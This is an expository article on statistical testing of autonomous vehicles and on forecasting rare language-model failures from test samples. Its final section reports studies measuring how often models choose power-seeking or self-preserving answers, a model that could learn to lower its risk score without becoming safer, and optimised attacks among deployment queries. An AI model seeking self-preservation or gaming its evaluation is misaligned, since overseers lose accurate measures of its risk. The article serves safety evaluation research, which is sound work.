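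Software updates break the second condition. If a company drives a million crash-free miles but spreads them evenly over four versions, the 250,000 miles on the latest version support only the claim that it crashes at most 12 times per million miles. To count the other 750,000 miles, the company must argue that the changes made nothing worse. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that each version needs some road testing of its own, because reliability doesn't necessarily improve from one version to the next.

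A staged course breaks the third condition because its designers choose how often each type of encounter appears. Suppose a car completes 4,200 runs without a failure, 300 for each of 14 types of encounter. If each type had appeared as often as it does on the road, we could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.07%. But if one type makes up half of all encounters on the road, its 300 runs only rule out a failure rate above about 1% for that type, which alone could give the car an overall failure rate of 0.5%. This calculation assumes that the 300 runs are representative of real encounters of that type, but designers usually choose harder ones.

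### The argument for a statistical foundation

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that scenario-based testing has no sound rule for when to stop, because a team can reach 100% coverage and still not know how often the car will crash. They propose measuring the probability of failure per scenario, with scenarios drawn as often as they occur in use. If type *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of real encounters and the car fails in a fraction *f*ᵢ of them, the overall probability of failure is the sum of *w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ over all types. Scenario tests can estimate each *f*ᵢ if their cases are representative within each type, or if the tester corrects for the difference by importance sampling, but the shares *w*ᵢ have to come from traffic data.

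They also question whether finding more faults makes a car much safer. Some software faults cause failures far more often than others. In 1980 Edward Adams studied large IBM systems and found many faults that each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Zhao and colleagues put the share of such faults at over 60%, while Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give about one third for what appear to be the same data. With either figure, a team could repair dozens of these faults and barely change the failure rate, because 1,000 of them together cause failures about as often as a single fault that shows up every five years.

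Wide use exposes very rare faults. If 100,000 copies of a program run continuously, a fault that causes an average of one failure per 5,000 years of running time will cause about 20 failures a year. A tester running ten copies would expect to wait 500 years for the first one.

Whether a staged course or ordinary driving is more likely to find a fault depends on which type of encounter triggers it. Suppose a team can run 10,000 tests and spreads them evenly over 100 types of encounter. A fault causes one failure in every 100,000 real encounters, and all the failures occur in one type of encounter. The table gives the chance that each kind of testing misses the fault, calculated with the formulas of Zhao and colleagues.

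| Share of traffic made up by the faulty type | Chance that the staged tests miss the fault | Chance that 10,000 ordinary encounters miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 90% |
| 10% | 99% | 90% |

In the first row, the course tests an unusual type of encounter far more often than driving would. In the second, most of its runs test types that don't contain the fault. This assumes the team has no idea where the fault is. An engineer who suspects a particular weakness can do much better than either.

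Even with the paper's proposed check on simulators, a claim about failure rates still needs a lot of real-world evidence. In an invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The team wants 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than 2 percentage points, but reaches only 83%, so it improves the simulator until it reaches 95%. It then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and, after allowing for the 2-point gap, concludes that the real rate is between 0.7% and 5.0%. But the 500 road scenarios alone give a range of 1.8% to 5.0%, so the simulation has not lowered the upper limit. For a failure that happens once in a million scenarios, a 2-point allowance would be useless, and certifying a small enough gap would require an enormous amount of road data.

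### The limits described in 1993

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software decades ago. A common target was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this isn't absurd, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. They asked whether anyone could show that software had met the target.

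If failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and the observer starts with no opinion about that rate, then a program that has run *t*₀ hours without a failure has a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of running another *t* hours without one. A program with 1,000 clean hours has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, but only a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the tester must observe a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years.

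Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli reached a similar result at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If software has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, one copy will run for an average of 1.14 million years before it fails. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

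Testing finds the frequent faults first, so each later repair takes longer and improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on an experimental program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, making the average time between failures 3.7 times longer took nearly 12 times as much total testing.

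Other kinds of evidence helped less than they had hoped. If a company's method has succeeded on ten projects out of ten, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the next project still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing, or about 8%. Several independently written versions of a program can outvote one faulty version, but in experiments the versions have tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof can show that a design has some property, but the description it starts from may not match the real world. Combining all of these gives more confidence than any one alone, but in their judgement not nearly enough to support a one-in-a-billion claim.

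Neither paper set one limit for every system. Butler and Finelli noted that testing is much quicker if a system receives few inputs in use and testers can run each one quickly. Software that handles one input a day could meet their target after about 1.3 years of tests lasting a tenth of a second each. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had read into their earlier work. They added that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, and that the main doubt was now whether the test equipment was correct.

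A language model developer can run three million test requests in a short time, which is enough in principle to support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in a million. But when failures are this rare, the automated grader's false alarms and missed failures could distort the result far more than chance would. The test requests must also resemble what users will ask.

### Adding prior evidence

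Before road testing begins, a car's developer may already have evidence about its safety, such as simulation results, experience with similar cars, and a simple backup system that stops the car if the main software misbehaves. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the test results. It starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before the test, and updates those probabilities using the results.

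The prior is hard to choose. An engineer may be able to defend being 90% sure that a car meets its design goal, but not an exact probability for every possible failure rate. If the test has few or no failures, the arbitrary details of the prior can largely determine the result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the lowest confidence given by any prior that fits those beliefs.

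Suppose a regulator requires fewer than *p* crashes per mile, and the assessor has confidence *θ* that the car meets a stricter goal, *ε*. If the car drives *n* miles without a crash, the worst prior puts all the good cars exactly at *ε* and all the bad ones just above *p*. The assessor's confidence that the car meets the requirement is then at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

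The table gives the crash-free miles needed for 95% confidence when *p* is 3 crashes per million miles and *ε* is a tenth of that.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Crash-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 million |
| 50% | 1.09 million |
| 80% | 580,000 |
| 90% | 280,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong prior evidence can thus shorten the test by almost three quarters from the million miles that the rule of three requires. The danger, shown in the last row, is that an assessor who was already 95% sure needs no test, even if that confidence was unjustified.

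A single crash greatly increases the number of miles needed. The calculation also requires the lowest failure rate the car could possibly have, given such things as tyre failures. If that rate is a thousandth of *p*, an assessor who started with 90% confidence needs about 2.6 million miles after one crash, instead of 280,000. The crash changes the worst prior, which now puts good cars so close to perfect that a crash is strong evidence that this car isn't one of them. An assessor who left the good cars at *ε* to be cautious would ask for only 1.1 million miles. Zhao and colleagues warn about assumptions like this, which look cautious but make the result too optimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) makes the related point that the worst prior depends on which prediction the assessor wants.

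The main objection is that strong priors are hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini had already calculated that a tester who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only 1,000 hours, essentially has to believe the claim before starting. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop the conservative method, still described finding suitable priors for self-driving cars as an open problem. The method protects an assessor from unstated assumptions in the prior, but it doesn't show whether the stated 90% should have been 50%.

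Confidence calculated from test records can also mislead if the records leave out important details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a car's planned movement. In an invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor interrupts twice without need and twice fails to interrupt when it should. If the log records only the total of four failures, the assessor can't tell how many were needless braking and how many were missed dangers. The paper shows that confidence calculated from such a log can be dangerously high even when the assessor tries to use the data conservatively. Detailed records are difficult to make because, after the monitor brakes, someone has to reconstruct whether the car would have crashed without it.

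According to Littlewood and Strigini, some engineers reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether because they consider such figures impossible to establish and a temptation to self-deception. These engineers would rather see better engineering practices. Their worry is reasonable for a figure like 10⁻⁹, which nobody can check before release. But a regulator choosing between two sets of practices still has to ask which leads to fewer accidents. A million representative miles on one version of the software can provide real evidence for the more modest claim of 3 crashes per million miles.

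## Searching for rare failures and estimating their rate

If a car crashes once in a million encounters, a test drawn from ordinary traffic will probably miss the crash. Testers therefore search for crashes with a program that chooses each new test case using the results of earlier ones. This may take only a few hundred simulations to find a failure that random cases would take tens of thousands to reveal. A crash found this way proves that the car can crash, but it doesn't show how often the car will crash in use, because the program picks cases that are likely to cause one.

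*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. A developer can repair software using only a list of failures, but a regulator deciding whether a car may carry passengers needs to know the probability of failure.

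### Searching by safety margin

Many searches use a safety margin, such as the closest distance between two ships minus the distance they must keep. The program runs a batch of cases, finds those with the smallest margins and runs similar cases next. The cross-entropy method, for example, might draw 100 cases at random, keep the ten with the smallest margins, fit a probability distribution to those ten and draw the next 100 from it. *Use of Falsification to Find Rare Failure Modes* examines several such methods, including cross-entropy, on a collision-avoidance algorithm for ships.

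If one in 10,000 possible cases leads to a crash, a tester choosing cases at random would need to run 10,000 on average to find one. If each batch instead narrowed the search to the worst tenth of the remaining cases, the fourth batch would contain about ten crashes.

This only works if margins shrink steadily as cases get closer to failure. Autoware got stuck in the small roundabout only when another car entered at one particular relative position. If the margins on either side of that position looked normal, a search would have nothing to guide it and would do no better than random testing. It could do worse if it had already settled on another part of the space.

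When each simulation is slow, testers can use a surrogate model, which predicts the results of cases they haven't run. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which estimates the margin of an untested case from the margins of similar tested ones. The estimate is more uncertain when the tested cases are less similar to the untested one. The table shows three invented candidates for the next run.

| Candidate | Predicted margin | Uncertainty | Lowest plausible margin |
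|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | ±0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | ±0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.6 | ±0.8 | −0.2 |

The program would run C next because C is the only candidate for which a failure is still plausible, even though it has the highest predicted margin. The program then updates its predictions and repeats until it finds a failure or the lowest plausible margin is positive everywhere.

*Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022) combines this approach with the temporal-logic margins described earlier. Tengesdal and Johansen point out that its simulations had no fixed obstacles and no uncertainty about the other ships, and that it doesn't discuss how the method would cope with more parameters. Stopping when every predicted margin is positive can also miss a small, isolated fault, because the prediction assumes that margins vary smoothly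 between tested cases.

### Adaptive stress testing

A search by margin may find a crash that requires a very unlikely series of events. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) instead looked for the most likely path to a failure in a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The method doesn't require access to the system's internal workings.

The simulation advances in steps, and at each step a program trained by reinforcement learning chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a turn by another vehicle. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so a less likely disturbance brings a lower reward. If the run ends without a failure, the program also receives a penalty that increases with how far the run was from a failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failure with the highest total reward is also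 the most likely one.

Even the exact probability of the most likely failure can be far below the overall failure rate. Suppose a simulated pedestrian makes ten successive movements near a road, and each ordinary movement has a probability of 90%. In one path to a crash, the pedestrian makes nine ordinary movements and then a sudden step into the road that has a probability of 1%. This path has a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.39%. Another path has seven ordinary movements and three unusual ones with a probability of 5% each, which gives 0.9⁷ × 0.05³, or about 0.006%. A program that searches for the most likely failure would select the first path. But if the second path had 1,000 equally likely variations, they would together have a probability of about 6%, roughly 15 times that of the first path.

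*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method, previously used on aircraft, to cars and compared two ways of searching. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose the disturbances, found failures more efficiently than a tree search that explored branching sequences of events, and the failures it found were more likely to occur. The paper recommends defining the target events more narrowly. A search rewarded for any collision might produce one in which a pedestrian walks into a stationary car, and a developer would learn little from it.

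*Identification of Failure Modes in the Collision Avoidance System* (2022) applied the method to a small passenger ferry. Sitorus and colleagues later tested a simulated ship by giving the program control of two other ships. The program could give each of these two ships up to five new waypoints, choosing an angle of no more than 30° at each, and the ships always had to make progress towards their destinations. It trained on 100 starting arrangements and then tried to cause a collision in each of them. The table compares three learning algorithms, each trained five times.

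| Learning algorithm | Collisions after first training run | Average of five runs | Range | Average training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO | 68 | 66.8 | 64–69 | 5.4 days |
| PPO | 58 | 65.2 | 58–71 | 6.0 days |
| Soft actor-critic | 54 | 51.8 | 43–57 | 7.1 days |

Recurrent PPO uses earlier observations as well as the current one, which could help because the simulator doesn't expose some of the ship's internal state. On average, it performed only slightly better than ordinary PPO, but its results varied less.

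The other two ships were steering to hit the ship under test, so the 68 collisions don't mean that it would collide in 68% of real encounters. The reward discouraged large changes in the chosen angle, using a bell curve centred on no change, and encouraged the ships to aim for an interception. That favours smooth paths, but a smooth path to a collision may still be very rare in real traffic. Before blaming the software, a developer would also have to check whether any manoeuvre could have avoided both ships.

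A search that finds no failure is hard to interpret. In one arrangement, PPO caused no collision, but the other two algorithms did. In another, only soft actor-critic caused one, by sending a slower ship out at a wide angle and then turning it sharply. A team using a single algorithm could have recorded either arrangement as safe. In other arrangements, none of the three caused a collision because the other ships were too slow or too far away to reach the ship under test. An earlier version of the method, with only one hostile ship, had found near-collisions but no collisions.

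Lee also describes a variant of the search that looks for situations in which one system fails and another doesn't. After a software update, a developer can use it to find cases that the old version handled and the new one doesn't. The result is still only a list of failures, and the new version could have a lower failure rate despite having some new ones.

### Importance sampling

To estimate a rate, a tester can make dangerous events more common in the test and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that an episode *x* occurs in ordinary traffic and *q*(*x*) the probability that it occurs in the test. Let *c*(*x*) be 1 if the car crashes in that episode and 0 if it doesn't. The crash rate per episode is the sum of *P*(*x*)*c*(*x*) over all possible episodes. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

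Σ *P*(*x*)*c*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *c*(*x*).

The right-hand side is the average result in the test when each crash counts as *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) crashes, a ratio called the episode's weight. To estimate this average, the tester adds up the weights of the episodes that crashed and divides by the total number of episodes. Any crash that could happen in ordinary traffic must also be possible in the test, or the estimate will leave it out.

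Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary episodes, and the tester stages it in 1 of every 10. Each staged cut-in has a weight of (1/100,000)/(1/10), or 1/10,000. In 1,000 episodes there are 100 cut-ins, and the car crashes in 20 of them and in no other episode. The estimated crash rate is

20 × (1/10,000) / 1,000 = 0.000002,

or two in a million per episode. A simpler calculation confirms this, because the car crashes in 20% of cut-ins and a cut-in occurs once in 100,000 episodes.

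With 20 crashes, the estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 43% either way, which gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 in a million. The tester would need about 10 million ordinary episodes to get the same precision. In 1,000 ordinary episodes, the chance of seeing even one crash would be 0.2%.

The tester must know how often the staged event occurs naturally. Testers can get this frequency from recorded traffic for cut-ins, but it is harder to find for unusual requests to a language model, so researchers testing language models may extrapolate from more common failures instead.

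### Splitting

Splitting estimates a crash rate without making the simulated drivers behave more dangerously. The tester runs ordinary simulations and stops those that reach a warning level, such as a gap of 10 metres. The program copies the stopped simulations, gives each copy different random events and continues them until some reach a more dangerous level. The probability of a crash is the probability of reaching the first level multiplied by the probabilities of getting from each level to the next, up to the crash itself.

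If a run must pass through six stages to end in a crash, and one run in ten gets through each stage, the crash rate is one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage, the tester would need 6,000 runs in total, while a million ordinary runs would produce only one crash on average. The later runs are also shorter because they start partway through.

Runs have to pass through the levels on their way to the failure. A car that suddenly fails to detect a pedestrian may go from a comfortable distance to an unavoidable crash without passing through any useful warning level. The tester must also be able to copy the driving software's internal state mid-run, which may be impossible with a commercial system.

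### From dense reinforcement learning to the Driving Intelligence Test

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato and colleagues (2018) used failures of weaker versions of a learned system to predict where the finished version might fail. In simulated driving and humanoid tasks, they tested those situations more often, then weighted the results to correct for this when estimating the failure rate. Their method found failures and estimated their rate several orders of magnitude faster than random testing, but it depends on the finished version sharing some weaknesses with the earlier ones.

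Traffic is harder to control than a single cut-in because many vehicles make decisions at every moment. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. Ordinary reinforcement learning worked poorly because most moments in a drive are uneventful, and the network learns almost nothing about crashes from them. The researchers removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They reported that the resulting test was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary simulated traffic.

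The Driving Intelligence Test, published in October 2026, belongs to the same line of research. Liu and colleagues explain that, for each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle might make at a given moment, a program multiplies the manoeuvre's natural probability by the chance that it would cause a crash with the car under test. Each vehicle's criticality is the sum of these products across its possible manoeuvres. The table gives an invented example with one relevant manoeuvre per vehicle.

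| Vehicle | Manoeuvre | Natural probability | Chance of a crash if it happens | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the next lane | Cuts in | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 0.0002 |
| Ahead | Brakes hard | 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.00005 |
| Far behind | Accelerates | 1 in 10 | 0% | 0 |

The program picks the vehicle in the next lane because it has the highest criticality. The other vehicles continue to behave naturally. The chosen vehicle's behaviour comes from a mixture of its natural behaviour and the dangerous manoeuvres, so it is much more likely to cut in but doesn't always do so. The program records a correction for how much it changed the probability at each moment, and multiplies these corrections to get the weight for the whole lap.

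The program can't calculate the chance of a crash for the car under test, because that car is a black box. It uses a model of human driving instead.

In this test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps and crashed an estimated 3.01 times per thousand miles, about a thousand times as often as human drivers. The laps took Liu and colleagues around 936 hours on cloud servers, and the crashes included head-on, sideswipe, angle and rear-end collisions. Autoware's rate includes impacts at a speed difference of less than 5 mph, and the human rate probably leaves out many minor collisions, but that could hardly account for a thousandfold difference.

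Autoware crashes so often that importance sampling was less necessary than for a good driver. In 32,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic, it would have had about 96 crashes, enough to estimate its crash rate to within 20%. A car as safe as a human driver would need about 32 million miles for the same precision. The Autoware result therefore gives limited evidence about how well the method would measure the much lower crash rates a developer would want before release.

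The laps also revealed faults that the 14 staged competencies had missed. Autoware got stuck in the small roundabout after another car encroached slightly, which made it plan a new path and triggered an error. Liu and colleagues reported this to the developers, who fixed it. At an intersection, Autoware stopped on a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. Its prediction software didn't take traffic lights into account.

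Both faults involved Autoware stopping when it should have kept going, so a search that rewarded only crashes might have missed them. They appeared because the car had to complete whole laps in traffic.

### How the estimate can go wrong

An importance-sampling estimate is unbiased only with respect to the traffic model. If dangerous cut-ins occur in 3 of every 100,000 episodes instead of the 1 in the model, the true crash rate in the worked example is six in a million. Running more episodes would only narrow the error bar around the wrong figure of two in a million.

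In the Michigan simulation, each driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. Liu and colleagues adjusted the chances of different errors until the mix of crashes was close to the local statistics. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with the real figure of 3.00.

That agreement shows the calibration worked, but crash records contain little information about events that people handle easily. A slight encroachment at a roundabout rarely causes a crash between human drivers, so the simulation could have ten times too many or too few of them and still match the records. If Autoware has trouble with such encroachments, its estimated failure rate could be wrong by a similar factor. Liu and colleagues also had no real data to check the simulation's traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights against.

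Even with a perfect traffic model, the test may rarely include the situations in which the car fails. Suppose the car in the worked example also has trouble with pedestrians who step out from behind a bus. This happens in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary episodes, and the car crashes in half of them, which raises the true crash rate from 2 to 52 per million episodes. The tester doesn't know about the problem and makes only cut-ins more common in the test.

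There is about a 96% chance that none of the 900 episodes without a staged cut-in will include such a pedestrian crash. The tester will then still report a rate of about two in a million, with an error bar from 1.1 to 2.9, when the true rate is 26 times higher. In the other 4% of tests, a single pedestrian crash with a weight of 1.11 will usually raise the estimate to about 1,100 in a million, 21 times the true rate. These errors average out over many repetitions, so the method is unbiased, but a tester who runs the test once will nearly always get a low estimate that looks precise.

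By the zero-failure bound, 900 ordinary episodes without a crash rule out only crash rates above about 0.3% in such episodes. The narrow error bar therefore applies only to cut-ins, and extending it to all driving assumes that the car hardly ever crashes in any other way.

The stand-in driver can create such a blind spot. If the human model can easily avoid a vehicle that drifts slowly towards the lane, the program will give the drift a criticality of zero and won't make it more common, even though the tested car may misjudge it. Liu and colleagues cite research in which more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A human-like model might rate many of those situations as safe.

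Long episodes are also difficult because the weights multiply. Suppose that at each critical moment the chosen vehicle has a 50% chance of behaving naturally and a 50% chance of making the dangerous manoeuvre. Each time it behaves naturally, the lap's weight is multiplied by about 2, so a lap with ten such moments has a weight of about 1,000. If the car then crashes for an unexpected reason, that one lap may add more to the estimated crash rate than all the staged crashes together.

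### Checks and replies

One check is to average the weights of all the episodes, including those without a crash. The result should be close to 1. In the worked example, 100 episodes have a weight of 1/10,000 and 900 have a weight of about 1.11, so the average is about 1. A very different figure would suggest a programming error or too few episodes. This check would not reveal the hidden problem with pedestrians, because the average would be close to 1 whether or not the car had it.

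The tester can also calculate how many crashes the estimate effectively depends on by squaring the sum of the crash weights and dividing by the sum of their squares. Twenty crashes with equal weights give 20. If 19 have a weight of 1/10,000 and one has a weight of 1/10, the result is about 1.04, so the estimate depends almost entirely on a single crash and its error bar is unreliable. The calculation doesn't account for types of crash that never appeared.

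The tester can avoid large weights by drawing some episodes from ordinary traffic. If a tenth of episodes are drawn this way and the weights are calculated for the whole mixture, no episode can have a weight above 10. In the Michigan test, Liu and colleagues also include some natural behaviour, partly to reduce the effect of errors in the stand-in driver. A larger share of ordinary traffic protects better against surprises but makes the test less efficient.

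A more direct check is to compare the weighted estimate with plain simulation for events that may be common enough to measure both ways, such as near misses or hard braking. If the two estimates disagree, the tester has found a problem before relying on the crash rate. If they agree, that is some evidence that the calculation is right, but the crash rate could still be wrong because near misses may have different causes from crashes.

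To look for blind spots, the tester can repeat the test with several stand-in drivers, such as a cautious one, an inattentive one and a model fitted to the tested car's own behaviour. A search method such as adaptive stress testing can also help. If it finds a crash with a pedestrian behind a bus, the tester can add such pedestrians to the staged events and run new episodes to estimate the rate. Reweighting the original episodes isn't enough, because they contain too few of these encounters. Neither method corrects a traffic model that has the wrong number of pedestrians behind buses.

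Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, object to relying on crash rates because estimating them requires accurate and complete data about how often people do dangerous things. They propose measuring what share of all possible scenarios is risky for a car. They argue that this share would rank highly automated cars with strong safety records in roughly the same order as their crash rates would.

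A ranking could help a buyer choose between two cars, but it wouldn't show whether either crashes less than 3 times per million miles. The share of scenarios a car fails also depends on the range the tester chooses. Suppose a car fails in 1% of scenarios with starting gaps of up to 50 metres. If the tester extends the limit to 100 metres and the car passes all the new scenarios, the share falls to 0.5%, although the car is no safer.

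## Forecasting how often a language model will misbehave

Developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but a popular model may then answer billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in the test can therefore still happen thousands of times a day.

Researchers have proposed two ways to forecast how often a language model will misbehave at deployment scale. One measures how close the model comes to misbehaving on each test query and extrapolates from the riskiest queries. The other, deployment simulation, has the new model write replies in past conversations and counts the bad ones.

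### Elicitation probability

A model's replies to the same query vary, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than a pass or fail, because two queries may both get a refusal in the test even though one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 50 and the other 1 in a billion.

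They use elicitation probabilities to define three measures of risk for a model that will receive *n* queries.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50% |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one bad reply if the model answers each query once: 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ) |

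Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk can differ greatly for the same model. If a million queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the worst-query risk is tiny and the behaviour frequency is zero for any reasonable threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

To forecast these measures, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

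log(share of queries scoring above *s*) ≈ *a* × *s* + *b*.

With 1,000 test queries, the highest score marks roughly the top 1 in 1,000 queries, and the tenth highest marks roughly the top 1 in 100. Extending the line through these scores gives a forecast for the top 1 in 100,000. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extremes such as record floods, gives some reason to expect a straight line but doesn't guarantee one.

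Along the line, −log *p* shrinks by the same fraction each time queries become ten times rarer. Suppose the top 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the top 1-in-1,000 query has a probability of one in 10,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log *p* falls by a third, from 6 to 4. The last three rows of the table continue that pattern.

| How rare the query is | −log₁₀ *p* | Elicitation probability |
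|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

If this line held for all rarer queries too, the model would give about 1.3 bad replies per million requests. A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but the chance of at least one bad reply would be about 12% over 100,000 requests and 74% over a million.

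About nine tenths of those bad replies would come from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000, which the test barely samples. The forecast therefore depends mostly on a part of the line with no data, and small changes in the test results can change it greatly. If the top 1-in-1,000 query had an elicitation probability of one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for the top 1-in-100,000 query would fall from 1.7% to 0.03%.

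### How accurate the extrapolation has been

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had a model write up to 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used small samples of these queries as tests and samples of 10,000 to 90,000 to simulate deployment. In most experiments, the behaviour they measured was the model producing one fixed harmful sentence per topic. They could calculate the exact probability of that sentence in a single pass through the model, whereas estimating the chance of any harmful answer would have required sampling many replies.

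The forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 47. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, so a method that usually errs high is preferable, but a developer can't tell in advance which forecasts are too low.

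The average error fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 test queries to about 22 with 1,000. Accuracy also depended heavily on which queries were in the test set. For behaviour frequency, a forecast from one random test set was off by a factor of about 6, while the average of forecasts from many test sets was off by a factor of about 2.4. A developer normally has only one test set, and so gets the less accurate forecast.

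In a smaller experiment, closer to what a developer would want to know, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether a telltale keyword appeared anywhere in them. Their forecasts of the risk from the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5. But the imagined deployments had at most 10,000 queries, and the probabilities of eliciting the keyword were large enough to detect in a few hundred replies, so the result is weak evidence about behaviour that occurs once in a million replies.

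Jones and colleagues also tried queries with no attacker involved. They wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then measured how likely each prompt was to make the model pick a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were off by about 5 percentage points on average. They acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may have little to do with what it does when it can act.

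Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later tested the method on messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The score was the probability that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

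They trace the error to three causes. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually pushes the forecast up. If the true relationship is not a straight line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. And if the deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test lacks, the forecast will be too low, because the line was fitted only to the other kinds. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the queries. A test of 44 queries had about an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. No method of fitting the line can correct this if a model's behaviour on common queries reveals little about its behaviour on the rare kind.

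Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose training the model itself until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. The model could learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in the reply. They checked for this in longer replies from a larger trained model and found no leaks. However, their largest trained model had only 8 billion parameters, and the training requires a large set of queries like those expected in use, which developers often lack.

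### Rare replies to ordinary tests

The extrapolation needs good estimates of elicitation probabilities, which take many samples to obtain when bad replies are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. With one reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 replies per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%. Some of that rise could come from errors by the automated grader. If it wrongly flagged just 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests even if every reply were harmless.

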